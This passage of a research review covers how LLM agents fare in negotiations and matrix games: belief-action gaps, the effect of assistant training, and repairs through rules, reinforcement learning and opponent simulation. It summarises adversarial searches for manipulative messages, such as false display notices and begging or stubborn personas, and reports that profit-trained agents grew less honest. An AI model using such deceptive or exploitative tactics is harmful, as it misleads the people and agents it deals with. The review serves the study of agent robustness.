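An agent can have the right goal and all the facts but lack the skill to use them, like the model that valued a bundle worth about 7 points at 475. Sobotka and colleagues' matrix games required very little skill. In their printed example, action A earns 4.2 or 4.4 points, depending on the opponent's move, and action B earns 9.6 or 7.9, so B is the right choice whatever the opponent does. With payoffs drawn at random, half of all games have such an action, and the rest only require comparing two averages.

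Part of the problem was a bias toward the letter A. The models often chose the best response to the decoded belief with a probability above 90 percent when that response was A, but the probability was much lower and varied widely when it was B. Changing the labels confirmed that the bias was toward the letter itself and not whichever action came first.

To test whether a little help would be enough, the researchers wrote the decoded belief into the prompt. This changed the models' choices considerably but did not consistently raise their payoffs. Cosentino and colleagues tried a different kind of help, requiring both negotiators to name something to concede and something to demand in return before each offer. Among informed pairs, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13 to 20 percent, and the deals they reached were no more efficient. In one example, the buyer offered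 a larger down payment for a higher trade-in value, and the seller replied by offering accessories for a lower trade-in value, so two sensible proposals brought them no closer to a deal.

The three models in the matrix games had to answer with a single letter. The gap between belief and action mostly disappeared with the newer GPT-5.4 mini in games with two actions, but it returned in games with three. So some models can play the better strategy only in the simplest games.

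Reasoning before answering might extend that reach. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, followed the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B through 30-round prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The model saw the last ten rounds. The researchers told it that there was a 70 percent chance of another round and asked which action "best serves your long-run interest". It played 50 games against each of five fixed opponents. After every sentence of its reasoning, they stopped it and had it choose from a list what kind of opponent it faced, and then whether to cooperate. These are the results for three of the opponents:

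| Opponent | Correct identification before reasoning | After reasoning | Probability of the best action before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

Once the model had worked out that its opponent always cooperated, it started defecting. In one game it cooperated for seven rounds and defected in the other 23. It earned 136 points, instead of the 90 it would have earned by always cooperating, and the opponent earned 21. Since the model exploited an opponent it recognized as harmless, kindness can't explain its losses elsewhere.

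Reasoning hurt the model's play against tit-for-tat, where the best action is to cooperate. In 94.6 percent of the rounds in which the model ended up misidentifying its opponent, it had identified the opponent correctly earlier and then changed its answer. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a player that always defects.

After ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat and a constant defector look identical, so the model lacked the information to tell them apart, but it could have found out by cooperating once. With a 70 percent chance of another round, returning to cooperation for good would earn an average of 7 points from then on against tit-for-tat, compared with 3.33 from continued defection. Against a constant defector, one cooperative move loses only 1 point. The move is worth making if the model thinks there is more than about a 21 percent chance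 that it faces tit-for-tat.

In most of these games, the model's belief about its opponent settled before its choice of action did, which suggests that the belief guided the choice. The researchers removed individual sentences to see which ones mattered, but they did not change the belief directly. They also studied only one fairly small model.

Retraining can also show that a better strategy exists. In one negotiation from *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), a buyer with a target of $209 accepted the full asking price of $275. After reinforcement learning on its payoff, the agent was less likely to give in after a refusal. This shows that the model could learn to hold out, but not that the original model could have done so during a game.

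### Does training as an assistant cause it?

A common explanation for these failures is that developers train models to be helpful assistants, which makes them agreeable even when they should bargain hard. Researchers can test this by comparing a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the version trained to be an assistant. *M-CARE* (2026), which found that some small models cooperated in every round and others far less, calls for this comparison. Few researchers have made it, and their results come mostly from matrix games.

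Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found a stronger internal tendency to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma in the base version of Llama-3-8B than in the assistant version. Further training restrained cooperation in this model, which does not support the simplest explanation, that such training makes models cooperative. The researchers suggest that the tendency comes from human-written text, but they did not test this.

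*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three stages of training in seven families of small open models: the base model, the model after training on example answers, and the model after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played 200 rounds of several social dilemmas together. In one, each of three players could give up some of their own payoff to benefit the other two. When the players could see the last 40 rounds, the base models did so in 53 to 54 percent of cases, the models trained on examples in 13 to 16 percent, and the fully trained models in 9 to 12 percent. Base models also cooperated more on average in each of the other five games with two actions.

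Showing models the last 40 rounds instead of the last two lowered cooperation by about 8 points in models trained on examples and 11 points in fully trained models, but by only about 1 point in base models. Greater agreeableness would have raised cooperation.

However, the base models' high rates may come from ignoring the payoffs rather than from kindness. In the paying game they chose each option about half the time, and the rate barely moved when the benefit to others more than doubled relative to the cost. So training may have made the models more responsive to payoffs and past defections rather than less generous. The models also played only with copies of themselves, so the results don't show which stage an adversary could exploit most.

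Poor use of information does not seem to start with assistant training either. Sobotka and colleagues found that base models have broadly similar gaps between what they observe, what they believe and how they act.

Deference to other people's claims may be different. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined why models agree with an opinion that a user has stated. The base model already had the mechanism, but after training, the ten components that most strongly carried the stated opinion had more than twice the effect. Agreeing with a user is not the same as believing a rival, but assistant training could plausibly make models more credulous in this way. Training could make a model more deferential in conversation and less cooperative in a matrix game, where players don't talk.

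*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that training can make an agent give way. One agent held 100 dollars and was told to keep as much as possible, but was allowed to give if that seemed reasonable. Another agent tried to raise money from it. In 1,049 games among fifteen agents, which agent held the money explained 47 percent of the variation in the amount given, while which agent asked for it explained only 2 percent. Without the most extreme holders, the figures were 22 and 4 percent.

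Sadab and colleagues had trained one of these agents, a version of Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 dialogues in which the assistant tried to persuade someone. The dialogues contained almost no refusals. As a holder, the original model gave away 12 percent of its money and the retrained one gave away 84 percent, although nothing in the training concerned giving money away. A different, smaller model's losses fell from 95 percent to 1 percent after it was trained to imitate two holders that never lost.

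This suggests that training on examples without refusals can make agents give way. It doesn't show that ordinary assistant training does, because persuasion dialogues are a different kind of training data. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* offers similar evidence. Training its agent only to imitate negotiations raised over-concession to 29.4 percent, while training on payoffs made the agent firmer. The content of the training seems to matter more than whether a model has been trained.

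Differences between companies' models fit this view but do not establish it. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* attributes them to each company's alignment methods, but companies also train their models on different text before alignment. Comparing training stages within one model family avoids that problem. The models that Liu, Du and colleagues used are public, so researchers could test each stage against a bargainer that begs, lies or never concedes, and see at which stage the losses begin.

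## What instructions, training and scale repair

Trying to repair an agent can also show what was wrong with it. If an agent sells too cheaply because it is inclined to agree, instructions or training should make it firmer with every counterpart. If it has a blind spot like KataGo's, the repair should stop the known attack, but a new adversary should then win through the same kind of mistake. Success against the old adversary fits both explanations, because KataGo also learned to withstand the original ring attack. Telling them apart requires training or searching for a new adversary after the repair, which few researchers have done.

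### Rules drawn from lost games

Wang, Politi and colleagues used their adversaries' successes to build a defence. For each target model, they selected the games in which it made a loss or, in the auction, in which the rival's surplus reached 25. The target read these games and summarised its mistakes as a short list of rules. The researchers added the list before the target's usual instructions, left its parameters unchanged, and had it play the same adversary again.

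In the ultimatum game, every target went from an average loss to an average gain:

| Target | Surplus without the rules | Surplus with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | −13.10 | 9.30 |
| Kimi-K2 | −2.40 | 5.70 |

Average surplus also became positive in the trade and the shared project, and no rival in the auction earned 25 or more. The models could therefore identify their mistakes in a transcript, and a short reminder prevented most of them.

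The repair is only partial, despite the change of sign. The confidence interval for Qwen3-32B has zero width, so it seems to have ended every game with a surplus of exactly 5, which means accepting 35 of the 100. The adversary would then still take 35 of the joint surplus of 40, compared with 21 before the search. Qwen3-32B no longer made dominated choices, but it still gave up far more to the adversary than it had to the ordinary player.

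How widely the repair works depends on the rules. "Never accept less than your cost" prevents every loss of this kind, whatever the adversary says, while "ignore claims that the display is reversed" protects against only that one lie. A useful comparison would be to give the targets the first rule, written by hand, and see whether learning from lost games adds anything. Testing the hardened agents with honest counterparts would also help, since an agent that refuses every deal avoids losses but makes no profit.

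Wang and colleagues also searched for new adversaries against the hardened targets. In what they call preliminary evidence, the targets held up in most settings, although a minority of cases needed further rounds of attack and repair. If this holds, most of these failures were easier to repair than KataGo's, which came back after every attempted repair. But each search tried at most 60 sets of instructions, far less effort than researchers spent attacking the repaired KataGo, so surviving a search is only modest evidence of robustness.

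### Training a buyer to hold firm

Liu, Chen and colleagues tested a different repair by training a buyer on Amazon listings with a reward that also taught it when to walk away. In some negotiations, the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, so any deal would lose the buyer money. If the budget was 50 and the cost 60, buying at 60 scored (50 − 60)/10 = −1, while leaving scored zero. Training reduced the share of cases in which the model offered more than its budget from about 10 percent to 0.1 percent, mostly in the first few training steps.

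The researchers then changed the seller's instructions to create three hostile personas. The begging seller pleads for a higher price, the insulting one threatens and abuses the buyer, and the unyielding one refuses nearly all offers. These are the buyers' average rewards, where 1 means capturing the whole surplus in every negotiation:

| Buyer | Neutral seller | Begging | Insulting | Unyielding |
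|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained buyer | 0.766 | 0.695 | 0.499 | 0.117 |
| Same model before training | 0.013 | −0.017 | −0.158 | −0.369 |
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort | 0.402 | 0.380 | 0.126 | −0.001 |

The trained buyer did best against every persona. Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute the other models' low scores against the begging seller to "artificial empathy", but begging lowered GPT-5.4's score by only 0.02 compared with the neutral seller. Most of the gap between GPT-5.4 and the trained buyer was also present against the neutral seller. GPT-4 conceded much more to feigned desperation in 2023, so this weakness may have faded without special training.

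Stubbornness remained effective. When GPT-5.4 reached a deal with the unyielding seller, it captured 1.6 percent of the surplus, paying almost its entire budget. Accepting was not a dominated choice, because walking away would have earned nothing. However, a seller who knows a buyer will accept such a deal has no reason to lower the price. The trained buyer captured 13 percent, but its reward was still 85 percent lower than against the neutral seller.

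Each persona applies a known form of pressure, so these results are evidence about resistance to pressure as well as average skill. The buyer also stayed firm with sellers unlike the one it had trained with, as we would expect if training had changed a general habit. But the personas are scripted, and none of the three relies on the false notices that worked so well in the ultimatum game. A seller trained against the finished buyer would be a harder test.

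### Better prices, less honesty

Training for profit can make an agent harder to pressure without making it less trusting. *Used Car Salesbots?* shows this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model that the researchers trained to haggle over groceries. Its only reward was its share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. In separate runs, they trained the buyer against a fixed seller, the seller against a fixed buyer, and one model in both roles against itself. They used two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and CISPO.

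When the trained buyer knew the seller's limit and the seller did not know the buyer's, prices fell by about 45 percent of the available surplus. When only the seller knew the other side's limit, training the seller raised prices by 35 percent of the surplus with GRPO and 47 percent with CISPO. In the CISPO run, the average price was above the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average.

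The trained agents also became less honest, although honesty was not part of the reward. On the judge's scale from 0 to 4, the buyer's honesty score fell by 0.35 and the seller's by up to 0.72. Price and honesty changed in the same directions as before when the researchers tested the agents on much more expensive goods.

Training did not reduce the buyer's credulity, which rose slightly, by 0.11 points, when neither side knew the other's limit. About ten separate training runs reproduced this rise, but it is small, and credulity scores depend on the judge. The reward gave the buyer little incentive to become suspicious, because the fixed seller had not been trained to deceive it. This kind of training teaches an agent to handle the counterparts it trains against.

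Removing the messages almost eliminated the trained buyer's effect on prices. The trained seller still got higher prices without messages, but in one condition the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 63 to 2.5 percent. The researchers conclude that the seller relies on aggressive offers. The drop in deals suggests that its messages had helped get those offers accepted.

When both sides had the training, results favoured the seller and fewer negotiations ended in a deal. Total surplus fell by up to 14 percent of what was available. An owner who trains an agent for profit may therefore gain against untrained counterparts but lose once the other side trains its agent too.

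### Why plain training makes agents greedy

The same problem is more severe in games that reward cooperation. Piche and colleagues trained several open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families against copies of themselves, rewarding each player for its own points. The games were a prisoner's dilemma with neutral action names, one about dividing hats, books and balls, and the coin game Trust-and-Split. Every model ended up greedy in every game. In the dividing game, the agents learned to demand the maximum of every item, even those worth ten times as much to the other player.

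Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the other player as part of a fixed environment. Against a fixed partner, defecting earns more in each round, so training makes both players defect more often until neither cooperates. The resulting agents are as hard to exploit as a player who always defects, but they earn little with each other.

Advantage Alignment, a method that Piche and colleagues adapted from small neural networks, aims to keep both cooperation and resistance. It starts from the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better the game went for a player after that action than in comparable games. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if the agent's own advantage was positive and less likely if it was negative. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

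*w*ₜ = *A*ₜ + βγ *B*ₜ (γ*A*ₜ₋₁ + γ²*A*ₜ₋₂ + …)

Here *w*ₜ is the weight that training gives to the action in round *t*, *A*ₜ is the agent's own advantage in that round, and *B*ₜ is the other player's. The bracket adds up the agent's advantages in earlier rounds, with a discount γ < 1 that makes recent rounds count more. β determines how much the second term matters.

The bracket is positive if earlier rounds went well for the agent, and training then reinforces actions that benefit the other player. If they went badly, the bracket is negative and training reinforces actions that hurt the other player. Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 2 for the other player, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. After one good round with an advantage of 2, the weight on cooperating is −1 + 0.9 × 2 × 1.8 = 2.24, so cooperation becomes more likely. After one bad round with an advantage of −2,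 the weight is −1 − 3.24 = −4.24, so cooperation becomes less likely. Without the second term, the weight would be −1 in both cases, and the agent would learn to defect regardless of what had happened before.

Piche and colleagues also estimated advantages by comparing games with the same random hands or item values, so that luck would not look like good play. They had agents practise against older versions of themselves, which kept them from adapting too closely to the latest version. Removing the new term made the agents greedy in all three test runs in all three games.

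### How well the reciprocal agents held up

The main experiments used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with eight training runs per game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned something close to tit-for-tat. They cooperated with each other and with constant cooperators, and against a constant defector they lost only the first round. The next table shows points per round in Trust-and-Split, where the cooperative agents had learned to maximise the two players' combined score:

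| Agent | With another of its kind | Against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

A greedy agent still earned slightly more than the Advantage Alignment agent it faced, but greed was no longer the better strategy, since the greedy agent earned 30.0 and a cooperative agent earned 37.1 against the same opponent. The Advantage Alignment agents were not entirely fair, since they earned 44.9 in their games with cooperative agents, who earned 37.1. In the item game, a greedy opponent earned 86.5 against Advantage Alignment agents and 141.7 against an agent that always cooperated.

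To test whether the repair held, Piche and colleagues then froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained new adversaries against them. Unlike the adversaries of GPT-OSS-120B and the repaired KataGo, these found no way to profit at the target's expense. They learned to cooperate because it earned them more than anything else they tried.

Still, the adversaries in this test were small models trained with one method, and they played the game the agents had practised. A stronger adversary might find a weakness that these missed. It is also unclear whether the agents would resist lies in a game they had never played.

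The method does not work reliably. Two of the eight runs became greedy instead of reciprocal. If those two earned the greedy agent's score of 27.5 in Trust-and-Split, the other six averaged about 46, and the table's figure of 41.6 would combine two quite different kinds of agent. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to Olmo3 7B, a model from another family, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed output. The method might work on Olmo3 with more tuning. Training also requires access to the other player's payoffs, although the finished agent does not need them.

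Instructions were not an adequate substitute for training. Prompting the untrained model to reciprocate produced behaviour like tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, but not reliable cooperation in the other two games. Reciprocating in the prisoner's dilemma only requires copying the other player's last move, while in Trust-and-Split the agent also has to judge whether a message was honest and a request was fair.

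### What more capable models get right

If the losses come from weak calculation, better models should avoid them without special instructions or training. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller negotiated how many units to trade and how much to pay for them. Each unit cost the seller 30 dollars to make and sold in shops for 60. Only the buyer knew whether demand would average 40 or 80 units.

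Evaluating such a contract takes some calculation. If demand averages 80, a buyer who orders 80 units can expect to sell about 76, because demand is sometimes lower and the buyer can't sell more than it ordered. The order is worth about $4,560 to the buyer and costs the seller $2,400, so any payment outside that range causes a loss for one side. Liang and Xu told both agents to reject loss-making offers and compared the results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side also draws the right conclusions from the other's offers.

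The share of negotiations that ended in a loss-making contract fell from 19.2 percent for the weakest tier of models to 0.6 percent for the middle tier and zero for the leading models. Nearly all the failures came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models in the study that do not reason before answering. They are also the oldest, so the effects of reasoning and age are hard to separate. In four-fifths of the cases examined, a buyer paid more than it could expect to earn. An instruction to refuse bad deals is thus of limited use to an agent that can't identify them.

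These negotiations were between ordinary agents, mostly copies of the same model, so they provide little evidence of how well a model resists an adversary. GPT-5.2 was in the tier that made no loss-making deals in Liang and Xu's main experiment. But in the ultimatum game of Wang, Politi and colleagues, where the arithmetic is far easier, it accepted deals that lost it about 20 points each on average, once a search had found effective messages. The instruction to reject losses and the presence of an adversary may each explain part of the difference.

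Capability also did not determine who got the surplus. When models played copies of themselves, buyers received an average of 70 percent of it with Alibaba's Qwen models, 50 percent with Google's and 40 percent with OpenAI's. Qwen3-Max, a leading model, kept only 27 percent when it sold to the leading models of the other two companies, and 21 percent against Gemini-3-Pro. But within OpenAI's family, the stronger model got the better deal whether it was buying or selling.

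All nine models also divided the surplus more evenly than the equilibrium does. When delay hurt the buyer much more than the seller, buyers received 40 percent of the surplus, compared with 13 percent in equilibrium. When the seller was the impatient side, buyers received 71 percent, compared with 91 percent in equilibrium. Agents in a strong position therefore gave up much of their advantage without any pressure.

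*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* covers far more models, and groups of up to ten players. It ranks models by their scores on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. An earlier thesis version compares each player's result with a fair-division baseline, such as the Nash bargaining solution, to see whether stronger models take more than a fair share. Stronger models generally earned more, but in the most competitive games a more capable model could do worse than a less capable one. These results measure average skill in ordinary play, not how much an opponent could take by exploiting an agent's known weakness.

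The evidence on anchoring is harder to interpret. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos and colleagues measured the correlation between the seller's first price and the final price when models played copies of themselves. It was 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with the 0.72 that Bianchi and colleagues had found for GPT-4. Anchoring seems to have persisted or grown stronger.

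But Ríos and colleagues expressed the opening and sale prices as positions between the seller's cost and the buyer's limit, which varied from game to game. If every seller opened at 55 and every sale closed at 50, the opening price could not explain any differences between games, yet both positions would rise and fall together as the cost and limit changed, producing a high correlation. The models favoured round opening prices such as 50 whatever the item had cost, so part of the reported correlation probably arises this way. An experiment that assigned different opening prices to otherwise identical games would show whether the opening price influences the sale price.

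The same study found large differences between models. In a multi-round ultimatum game, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept an average of 83 of the 100 when it made the first proposal to GPT-4.1 mini. Any positive share was better than nothing in this version, so GPT-4.1 mini may have been facing a better bargainer rather than making a dominated choice.

### Longer thinking and simulated opponents

Giving a model more time to reason has had mixed results. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* found no reliable gain. When Liang and Xu increased GPT-5.2's reasoning effort, it reached agreement sooner, but its share of the surplus did not change significantly. *PieArena* found that putting a supporting framework around models helped weaker ones a lot and leading ones only modestly.

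What the model does with the extra computation may matter more. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, developed a method for agents that negotiate with the same counterpart many times. It addresses the gap that Cosentino and colleagues found between knowing what a counterpart wants and using that knowledge. Before each move, the agent goes through four steps:

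1. A second language model reads the earlier negotiations, summarises the counterpart's habits and takes on its role.
2. The agent thinks of five different strategies and writes a message and offer for each.
3. It plays out the rest of the negotiation for each one, with the second model answering for the counterpart.
4. It sends the message and offer that earned the most in simulation.

The approach is based on fictitious play, in which a player repeatedly chooses the best response to the other side's average past behaviour. Liu, Wang and colleagues compared it with four alternatives using Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 in two games and two roles. It had the highest average gain in 11 of the 12 comparisons, though some leads were much smaller than the margin of error. For the two models that could reason at length, extra thinking alone lowered the average result in four of eight cases.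 Having a model do all the steps in one long answer did worse than the full method in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

The counterparts kept a record of past games and changed their behaviour, and some used other published methods for learning from experience. This makes the test harder than one against a fixed opponent, but none of the counterparts searched for a weakness in the method. An adversary could concede readily for several negotiations and then stop. The simulation would predict further concessions, leading the agent to make an offer that no longer worked. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that the method's loss is limited by the errors in its predictions, but this offers little protection against a counterpart that makes those errors large on purpose.

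They also prove that no single strategy is best against every opponent. A seller might accept a very low price only if the buyer first says a particular sentence. A buyer who doesn't know the sentence misses nearly all of the possible gain, and a different seller could require a different sentence. This limits what any repair can achieve, but it does not make exploitation unavoidable. The seller gains nothing by demanding the sentence, and the buyer can still guarantee that it never pays more than its limit.

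### Which models have been tested

The newest models named in these studies of repair and scale are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which *Used Car Salesbots?* had haggle only with copies of themselves. Erdogan and colleagues tested the more recent GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, also only against copies. In Tabacof and Joglekar's experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 faced sellers trained for profit, but trained against other models. The search for profitable instructions, which produced the largest losses in negotiation, has included no model newer than GPT-5.2.
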